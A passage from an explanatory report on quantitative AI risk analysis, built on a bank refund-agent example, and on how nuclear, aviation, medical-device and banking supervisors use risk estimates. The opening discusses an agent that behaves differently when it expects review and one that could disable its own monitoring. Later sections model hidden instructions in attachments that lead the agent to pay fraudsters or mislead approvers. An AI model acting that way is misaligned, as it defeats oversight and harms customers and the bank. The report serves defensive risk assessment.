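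The adversary approach has its own problems. A fraudster wants money, which limits what they are likely to do, but nobody knows what the refund agent would want, or whether it has any aim that lasts from one claim to the next. No safeguard holds against an opponent of unlimited ability, so analysts who assume the worst have to set some limit to the abilities they assume, preferably with evidence from tests. They may also overlook a simple cause, such as the ten-day target. If the bank treated the false withdrawals as sabotage, it might replace the model but keep the target, and the next agent could do the same thing.

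Evidence can sometimes help decide between them. If the agent is failing like a component, false withdrawals should be most common among claims with some awkward feature, such as an unreadable attachment, and should become rarer once the bank corrects its instructions. If it is acting like an adversary, false withdrawals should vary with the chance of a check. The bank could compare claims that differ only in whether the agent had reason to expect a review. A clear difference would be a warning, though finding none in a small sample would not prove much.

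Overseers can act before they establish what an agent intended. NIST, NSA and CISA define control incidents by what the agent did, without reference to its intentions, and recommend responding with established cybersecurity practices. These include securing the monitors and verifying that containment works before the agent resumes activity.

The effort put into such precautions should depend on what the agent could do if the component approach proved wrong. The refund agent can pay at most €500 at a time and has few tools, so the bank can treat most of its failures as ordinary faults and add a few simple protections, such as logs that the agent can't edit. A developer whose agent writes code and has access to the company's monitoring software has much more reason to plan for an adversary, because a single failure could disable the monitoring that would have revealed it.

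## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

The bank's analysts now have a long list of failures and attacks, and the bank can't deal with all of them at once. They need to estimate how often each one would cause harm and how serious that harm would be. The bank must also decide how much harm it will accept, preferably before it sees the estimates. (The bank's figures are illustrative throughout.)

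### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. It has the same "and" and "or" branches as an attack tree, but analysts fill it with failures and probabilities instead of an attacker's steps and costs. If events A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

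The subtraction in the second line avoids counting the cases in which both events happen twice.

Suppose the unwanted event is that a valid claim remains unpaid after ten days. The bank's analysts might trace it to four combinations of causes:

- The agent refuses the claim, and the customer does not complain.
- The agent refuses the claim, and a clerk upholds the refusal when the customer complains.
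- The claim exceeds €500, the approver is away, and nobody stands in.
- The payment system is down for ten days.

Each of these is a minimal cut set, a combination that is enough to cause the unwanted event but would not be enough if any one part were missing. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which scenarios to quantify first. A set with a single member, such as the failure of the payment system, deserves attention because no second safeguard would prevent the event.

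However, the size of a set is only a first guide. A ten-day payment system failure may never happen, whereas the agent wrongly refuses about ten valid claims a month. If seven of those customers don't complain, and clerks uphold one of the three refusals that reach them, eight valid claims stay unpaid. Training the clerks better could correct at most one more wrong refusal a month, because the other seven customers never contact a clerk.

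Fault trees suit machines whose parts fail in known ways. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can fail in ways that the tree does not include. The bank can still use a fault tree if it treats "the agent refuses a valid claim" as one event, measures its frequency in tests, and repeats the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### An event tree for hidden instructions

An event tree runs forwards from a single event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Analysts often combine it with a fault tree, which they use to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail.

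Suppose that 10 of the month's 10,000 claims carry hidden instructions to pay a fraudster, and that the agent follows 20 per cent of them. The bank has also added a filter, a separate program that scans the attachment before any money moves and stops half of the resulting fraudulent payments.

| Stage | Assumption | Claims remaining per month |
|---|---|---|
| An attachment carries hidden instructions | 10 a month | 10 |
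| The agent obeys them | 20% | 2 |
| The filter fails to stop the payment | 50% | 1 |

One wrongful payment a month therefore remains before human review. Humans do not review payments of up to €500, so the bank could lose up to €500 a month this way.

This result conflicts with the bank's FMEA, whose occurrence score for hidden instructions implied about one success every ten months. The new figures imply that the agent obeys such instructions twice a month before the filter acts, or 20 times as often. At least one estimate must be wrong, and the bank can test the agent to find out which.

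The obedience rate has a large effect on the result. At 5 per cent, 0.25 wrongful payments a month remain, or one every four months, while at 50 per cent, 2.5 a month remain. If the bank tests 50 attachments with hidden instructions and the agent obeys ten, the best estimate of the rate is 20 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent.

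### When safeguards fail together

The calculation also assumes that the filter is as likely to stop an attachment the agent would obey as one it would ignore. Suppose instead that half of the fraudsters use old tricks and half use new ones. The agent ignores all the old tricks but obeys 40 per cent of the new ones. The filter stops 90 per cent of the old tricks but only 10 per cent of the new ones, because its developers studied the same published attacks as the agent's developers.

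Tests of each part would still show the agent obeying two of the ten attachments, or 20 per cent, and the filter recognising five, or half. But both attachments that the agent obeys use new tricks, which the filter stops only 10 per cent of the time. The number of wrongful payments is therefore 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a month, not 1.

| Hidden instructions the agent obeys | Wrongful payments a month if the filter stops half | If it stops only 10% |
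|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Assuming that the agent and the filter fail independently is dangerous because testing them separately can't show whether the assumption is wrong. The bank has to run them together on the same attachments and count the payments that get past both.

Human review may also depend on the agent. For a claim above €500, an attacker could use the hidden text to make the agent write "receipt genuine" in its summary, and the approver sees only the summary. An analyst who assumed that the approver would catch 80 per cent of these false claims, as with ordinary forgeries, would overestimate the protection that review provides.

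Fraudsters also adapt. If all ten switched to the new tricks, the agent would obey four of them and 3.6 payments a month would get through.

### Expert elicitation

Often nobody has data on a step, so analysts have to ask experts. Experts who are asked informally are prone to familiar errors. For example, a fraud investigator who has just dealt with a spectacular case will probably overestimate how common such cases are. Structured expert elicitation is meant to limit these errors with fixed rules. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, which makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the rest. They then read a summary of the group's answers and reasons and revise their own.

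A variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk between two private rounds of estimates. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the final estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used this protocol to turn an AI test score into a probability. In its scenario, criminals trick their way into a large American company's systems, install malware, and steal data or money. The experts considered only whether the criminals would succeed in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25 per cent chance of this without AI.

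The experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if it were the hardest one their language model could solve. Their answers implied a chance of 30 to 35 per cent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve even the hardest puzzles.

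Much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B replied that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to work in a messy environment. It also argued that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55 to 60 per cent in Group A and 33 per cent in Group B. Testing models on more puzzles would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what success at puzzles shows. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the real step more closely.

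The study was a small pilot. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The others had about 15 minutes for each task and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, which some felt had nudged their estimates upwards. They asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had, which the scenario did not specify. The experts may therefore have been estimating different things. This makes the percentages weak evidence about malware, but the study identified the disagreement that researchers would need to resolve.

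### Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks

A single best guess hides uncertainty. Suppose the bank considers obedience rates of 5, 20 and 50 per cent equally likely, and can't tell whether the filter stops half or only 10 per cent of the payments that reach it. The last table shows the results for all six combinations. They average 1.75 wrongful payments a month, and there is a one-in-six chance that the true rate is 4.5.

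When uncertain quantities have too many combinations to list, a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate how often each result occurs. A computer draws a value for each quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation can't correct bad inputs. For example, if high obedience and a weak filter tend to occur together but the program draws their values independently, the simulation will underestimate how often the worst results occur.

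A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others, with a probability for each combination. For the refund agent, arrows would run from "type of trick" to "agent obeys" and to "filter stops the payment". The analysts can then change one quantity and see how the others change, or enter an observation and reason back to its cause. Suppose the filter scans all attachments and the bank logs those the filter recognises. On the earlier figures, nine out of ten entries would involve old tricks, which the agent ignores anyway. A manager who read the log would conclude that the agent resists hidden instructions very well, but the log would leave out the tricks the filter missed.

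Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined all three methods in nine models of cyberattacks. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as a product:

damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

AI can raise any of these four factors. If it raised each by 50%, the damage would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and errors in estimating the factors multiply in the same way.

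The probability of success is itself a product with one term for each step of the attack. The experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, and for a given score on an AI test, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. They also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for each factor, and the researchers fitted a curve to these answers before running the simulation. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the curve's average is:

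average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For example, suppose fraudsters send the bank at least 5, most likely 10 and at most 45 attachments with hidden instructions a month. The estimated average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6 = 15, so an analyst who used only the most likely value would underestimate the number of attacks by a third.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased total risk compared with attacks that made little or no use of AI. AI that could solve every task in the two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, increased it significantly further. AI did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers, and no single factor explained the increase. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there, and disrupting or destroying systems and data.

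These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Human experts assessed only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and each had to supply up to 50 sets of estimates per round. For the other eight, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

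On the ransomware model, where Claude's estimates could be compared with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large. The eight other models may therefore understate the risk, though nobody knows whether the experts were closer to the truth. One expert gave a factor a value with AI that was only a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

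Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They published the numbers so that critics could point to which estimate they reject, which is hard to do with a verdict such as "medium risk".

### Bands and risk matrices

When evidence is this thin, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating within wide bands, such as factors of ten, instead of looking for a precise probability. As Touzet and colleagues summarise the scheme, it has six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and levels of likelihood numbered from 0 to 8, each with defined odds. A table combines the two into ten levels of risk. For likelihood, the assessors multiply three probabilities:

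P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose a model certainly has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it within a year is 1 per cent, and such misuse has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm. A second assessor who put the chance of misuse at 2 per cent would get 1 in 1,000. Both results might well fall in the same risk band, in which case the assessors could make a decision without settling their disagreement. The formula suits misuse, but wrongful refusals involve no misuser, so estimating their risk requires a different chain of events.

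A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, in which the colour or number of each cell shows the priority of the risks in it. The statistician Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can mislead even when people fill them in correctly. The grids put very different risks in the same cell and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

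Suppose the bank calls a yearly probability above 10 per cent "high" and a loss above €10,000 "high". A failure with an 11 per cent chance of costing €11,000 is high on both scales, so its cell is red. A failure with a 9 per cent chance of costing €1 million is high on only one scale, so its cell is amber. But the expected loss is about €1,200 for the red failure and €90,000 for the amber one, and the amber failure would also cost far more if it happened.

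Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice, when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many AI risks follow this pattern. Severity is also hard to classify when it is uncertain. If a leak of customers' data would probably cost €5,000 but might cost €5 million, one analyst will rate its severity low and another high.

Risk matrices remain popular for good reasons. A manager can read one in a minute without training in statistics, and a team that has to choose a cell must at least discuss how likely and how severe the harm would be. Matrices also allow rough comparisons between very different dangers. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, puts pandemics and cyberattacks on the same grid. Precise figures can mislead too. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers more weight than they deserve.

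Careful design removes some of the errors. Suppose each level on both scales covers a factor of ten, and the priority depends on the sum of the two levels. Then the matrix will correctly order the expected losses of any two risks whose sums differ by at least two. The bank could use such a matrix to present its risks, provided that it keeps the estimates behind each cell and uses them when a decision is close.

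### Why capability is an input to risk

Much published work on the risks of advanced AI measures what models can do, but a capability score is only one input to an estimate of harm. The formula for cyberattacks has no term for a score of 55 per cent on Cybench, so someone must first judge how a model with that score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they do. The same score could mean far more risk if anyone can download the model than if only trusted staff can use it.

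Researchers can measure part of this link by studying uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance on a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the most relevant biological experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

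The trial is better evidence about real-world use than a written test, because participants had to physically do the work. But it could have missed a real effect, even though it found no significant difference. Suppose that one novice in 20 would finish the tasks without AI and one in ten would finish with it. A trial with two groups of about 76 people would fail to detect that difference at least three times in four. The result rules out a dramatic benefit from those models for such novices, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects or about trained biologists.

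The finding also applies to models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on the participants' conversations with the models. Besides the novices' lack of hands-on experience, an obstacle was that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. A 2026 model got both right. If bad advice held the novices back, the trial is weak evidence about what they could do with current models. Finding out would require running such trials again.

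NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft of guidance for uplift studies, open for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. These studies are hard to design. The developer may replace the model before the study ends. Participants in the group without AI may use search engines that now include it, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. People also vary in how well they use AI, so an average can hide a few participants who gained a lot, and for some kinds of misuse those few matter most.

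### Absolute criteria

Once the bank has estimated the risk, it must compare the estimate with a criterion. An absolute criterion limits the risk itself, as numerical limits do in aviation and nuclear power. The bank's limit is one wrongful refusal per 1,000 valid claims. If 9,000 of the month's claims are valid, it can tolerate nine wrongful refusals. The agent makes ten, so it fails. But only eight of those claims are still unpaid after customers complain, so the agent passes if the bank counts only those. The bank should have specified, before it saw the results, whether the limit applied to all wrongful refusals or only to those that remained after complaints.

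The criterion also has to match the kind of estimate available. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell with six levels: identifying a hazard, the worst case, a plausible upper bound, a single best estimate, a single probability curve, and a set of curves that show how far experts disagree. For wrongful payments by the refund agent, the worst case is the €5 million a month that its permissions allow. For those caused by hidden instructions, a plausible upper bound is 4.5 payments, or €2,250, and the first estimate was €500. If the bank could tolerate the worst case, it would need no probabilities. A daily cap on the agent's total payments would lower the worst case directly, so the bank may prefer to set one before it refines its estimates.

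*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. Society might, for example, accept a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm but reject a 5 per cent chance. If safeguards can't bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it. Developers would classify each system repeatedly, from before its main training until after its release.

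Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start because analysts already know roughly how much damage attacks do without AI, victims report many incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. Other harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, are much harder to express in numbers. For those, they suggest defining tiers by representative scenarios, and by capabilities only where scenarios don't work either. They also note that AI companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable, although this is a political question and other people bear much of the risk.

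### Marginal risk

Another approach is to compare the risk with a system to the risk without it. The difference is the system's marginal risk. If the bank's clerks used to refuse 15 valid claims a month and the agent refuses 10, the agent's marginal risk is negative, and going back to the clerks would harm five more customers a month. Under an absolute limit of nine, the bank would still have to reject the agent. The comparison is the better guide here to whether to keep the agent, but the limit still gives the bank a reason to improve it.

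For misuse, a model is usually compared with the tools people already have, such as search engines. This avoids counting information that anyone can find in a library as a risk from the model. In the pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the models of early 2025 raised the criminals' chance of success by five to ten percentage points.

Estimates of added risk depend on the baseline, and developers have an interest in choosing a convenient one. Suppose each new model raises some risk by 10 per cent over its predecessor, and the developer considers each increase small enough to accept. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level, although nobody approved an increase of that size. A similar problem arises between companies if each argues that its competitors already offer an equally dangerous model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues avoid this in their cyber models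 by comparing every level of AI ability with the same baseline, in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

### Capability thresholds

Leading AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls them Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for models that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" threshold for models that could create new routes.

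Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

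The best argument for thresholds is that developers can measure capabilities now. A test takes days or weeks, other researchers can repeat it, and nobody has to guess how many terrorists or criminals will try to use the model. A threshold also commits the developer to act before any harm occurs, whereas a reliable estimate of the probability of a biological attack might not be possible until one has happened.

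However, a threshold leaves out the same things as a capability score, such as the attackers and their targets. A developer using one also can't tell how far a safeguard reduces the risk, because they never estimated the risk without it. Caputo and colleagues add that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting may reveal more. A model may also be weak at most of the tested tasks but very strong at the one that matters.

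Thresholds for single models do not account for risk accumulated across models either. If each of ten models independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a disaster, the yearly chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. All ten developers could stay below their own thresholds without anyone having decided that a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent was acceptable.

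Some developers supplement thresholds with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has introduced them too, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety case can cover safeguards and conditions of use, but it has to be very well supported. If it depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36 per cent. Touzet and colleagues also cite a warning by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. They therefore recommend that safety cases use risk models as evidence rather than replace them.

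Developers could keep the practical advantages of thresholds by deriving them from risk estimates. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards once its model would give the criminals in the malware scenario a 50 per cent chance of success. A model that can solve the fourth puzzle has already passed that point by Group A's estimates but is still well below it by Group B's. The developer would have to choose which group's estimates to use, and if it published its reasons along with the threshold, a regulator could challenge the choice.

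## How nuclear power, aviation, medicine and banking use risk analysis in supervision

Supervisors of reactors, aircraft, medical devices and banks have long had to decide how to respond to a company's risk analysis, and each has rules that link the analysis to an action, such as an extra inspection, a product recall or a higher capital requirement. Many people want AI regulators to copy these arrangements. Whether regulators can do so depends on the assumptions behind them.

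### Design basis accidents in nuclear power

The oldest method of assessing reactor safety makes little use of probability. Engineers assume that a severe accident happens, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. They choose pessimistic values for anything they are unsure about, then calculate whether the remaining equipment can keep the fuel from overheating. In the US, a design traditionally passes only if the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

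In deterministic safety analysis, the assumed accident is called a design basis accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which supervises American reactors, defines it in *Design-basis accident* as one that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also covers independent verification of the analysis.

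The analysis gives inspectors specific things to check. If it assumes a pump reaches full flow within 30 seconds, an inspector can watch a test to see whether it does. The plant's licence also limits how long the reactor may run while such a pump is out of service.

The weak point of an official list of accidents is the choice of what to include. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, recounts that the manufacturer General Electric argued in the 1960s that the list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents.

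### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In a 1957 study, it estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people, but it could say only that such an accident was extremely improbable. In the mid-1960s it tried to calculate the probability. One estimate showed only that major accidents would occur no more than once every 500 reactor-years, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another put the frequency between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion reactor-years. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

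In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again. Stephen Hanauer, one of the AEC's technical advisers, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, combining event trees with fault trees. It became WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study that Kaplan and Garrick later defended.

Most officials expected the US Reactor Safety Study to confirm that the odds of a meltdown were one in a million. Its 1974 draft put them at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost 60 times as high. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. Large pipe ruptures, which regulators had concentrated on, contributed much less.

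Critics attacked WASH-1400's data and calculations. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an outside committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and objected that the executive summary concealed the uncertainty. NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operators' errors led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had identified both as important contributors to the risk, and the commissions that investigated the accident called for more analysis of this kind. The accident supported the study's ranking of scenarios much more than its probabilities, since one meltdown can't confirm an estimate of one in 17,000.

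NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the modern form of nuclear risk analysis into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often accidents damage the reactor core. Level 2 estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity from the plant. Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and damage to the environment. NRC considers Level 1 fairly precise and Level 3 the least precise, because Level 3 results depend on conditions such as the wind.

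In daily supervision, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the frequency of core damage as a proxy for harm to the public. AI capability thresholds are a similar proxy, but they usually lack a worked-out equivalent of Levels 2 and 3 of nuclear risk analysis, which estimate radioactive releases and their effects on the public.

### How NRC grades inspection findings

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, inspectors look for equipment that is in poor condition because of something the operator did badly. NRC then estimates how much the lapse raised the core damage frequency (CDF) for the year:

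ΔCDF = (CDF with the fault − normal CDF) × fraction of the year that the fault lasted

The size of the increase determines a colour. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives these bands, which also cover large early releases of radioactivity:

| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
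| Green | Very low | Up to 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and a badly maintained pump raises it to 22 × 10⁻⁵ until someone repairs it. If the fault lasts a tenth of a year, the increase is 20 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the finding is Yellow. It would have been White if the operator had repaired the pump within 18 days, and Green within about 44 hours, so the operator has a strong reason to notice faults quickly.

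Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024) explains that the wide spacing limits false alarms and gives operators time to correct a problem before it worsens.

NRC then uses the colours, together with figures that operators report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to place each plant in one of the five columns of an action matrix (NRC's *ROP Framework* describes the whole sequence). A plant in the first column receives only routine inspections. In the second, inspectors also check that the operator has considered whether its safety culture contributed to the problem, and in the third they investigate this themselves. NRC can suspend a plant's licence for the worst performance.

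NRC calls this process "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because officials consider other evidence besides the calculated risk. NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) requires staff to question the assumptions that most affect a result. If two risk models of the same plant give different results, staff must understand why before they choose a colour for the finding. They listen to the operator but do not negotiate, and the operator may appeal. Even an experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training before starting independent risk analysis. NRC allows itself 255 days to settle a finding.

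NRC's commissioners relaxed the process in January (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). White findings that operators identify themselves will no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors will still follow them up. This rewards operators for looking for their own faults. Several White findings together will also no longer move a plant from the second column to the third. Two findings of 9 × 10⁻⁶ each add up to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which would be Yellow as a single finding, so NRC may now respond less strongly to several small lapses than to one lapse of the same total size.

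In March, NRC's commissioners voted for a reduced inspection programme. Together with other changes, some still proposed, it would cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. NRC justifies the cut partly by citing the industry's improved performance.

### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Aviation authorities require more serious failures on large aircraft to be rarer. Each "catastrophic" failure condition, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, may occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. The limits for less severe conditions are once in 10 million flight-hours ("hazardous") and once in 100,000 ("major").

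The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up an overall target. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The authorities assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure rate below one per billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. They would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

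Manufacturers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of individual components. If two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. As with the bank's refund agent and its filter, this calculation is wrong if the two share a weakness. The authorities therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't avoid installing a backup by arguing that one sensor is extremely reliable.

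Authorities do not accept a calculated failure rate for software, because software doesn't wear out and its faults are design errors. Instead, the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the program. For the most critical software, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it.

These rules depend on someone classifying the failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the rule against single failures did not apply. The US aviation authority, the FAA, had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed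 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the aircraft.

Once an aircraft is in service, airlines watch for new hazards through safety management systems. These have four parts: a safety policy with an accountable executive, a procedure for finding hazards and controlling risks, checks that the controls work, and training and communication. If an airline's flight data show that its pilots often approach an airport too fast, for example, the airline changes the approach procedure and then checks whether fast approaches become rarer. An inspector can ask to see the change and its result, which are better evidence than a manual describing how the airline manages safety.

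### The risk file for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. Its steps are much like those in ISO 31000 and start from the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse. At the end, manufacturers judge whether the device's medical benefits outweigh the overall remaining risk.

The standard's guidance divides the probability of harm into two parts:

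P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, if that situation occurs)

Suppose a pump that delivers a drug into a vein gives an overdose once in 100,000 uses, and one overdose in 20 causes serious injury. The probability of serious injury is then one in 2 million per use. Engineers can estimate how often the pump fails, but they need doctors to estimate how often an overdose injures a patient. When nobody can estimate a probability, which is common for software faults, the manufacturer evaluates the risk by how severe the harm could be.

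The manufacturer keeps the results in a risk management file. For each hazard, a reviewer must be able to find the analysis, the safeguard, the evidence that the safeguard works and the judgement about the remaining risk. In Europe, companies known as notified bodies review the file for most higher-risk devices before sale. A reviewer can pick one hazard, such as an overdose, and follow it through the file to see whether a step is missing.

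After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep the file up to date by collecting complaints, service records and news of similar devices, and checking whether they reveal a new hazard or contradict an estimate. If the file estimated one overdose per 100,000 uses and hospitals report six, the manufacturer must reconsider the risk and decide what to do about pumps already in use. It must also report serious injuries to the regulator, which can compare reports from different manufacturers and press for a recall.

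### Model risk in banking

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on the risk that such a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. Its central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed. The reviewers examined the model's theory, monitored its performance and compared its predictions with what happened. Government examiners then assessed how well the bank carried out these reviews.

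Supervisors also test some models directly. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a traffic-light test for models of trading losses. Each day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Days when it exceeds the forecast are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 of them in 250 trading days. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. With five to nine it is in the yellow zone, and the supervisor may require more capital. With ten or more it is in the red zone, and the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. An accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more exceptions but only a 0.03 per cent chance of producing ten or more, which is why supervisors have more discretion in the yellow zone.

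In April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) (Bulletin 2026-13) announces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

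The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank with the refund agent were a large American one, the guidance would cover a statistical model that scores claims for signs of fraud, but not the agent that reads the score and refuses the claim. The agencies had some reason for this, since a test like the traffic lights is hard to apply to a system that writes letters and chooses its own steps. But the exclusion leaves banks without shared expectations for validating the systems they understand least. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of such AI, and a separate OCC framework for examiners now covers AI in customer service.

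### What the four sectors have in common

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. The same combination appears in medical devices.

| Sector | Hard requirement | Use of probabilities | How supervisors challenge the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
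| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand design basis accidents | Core damage frequency determines the grade of a finding | NRC's analysts question assumptions and use their own plant models |
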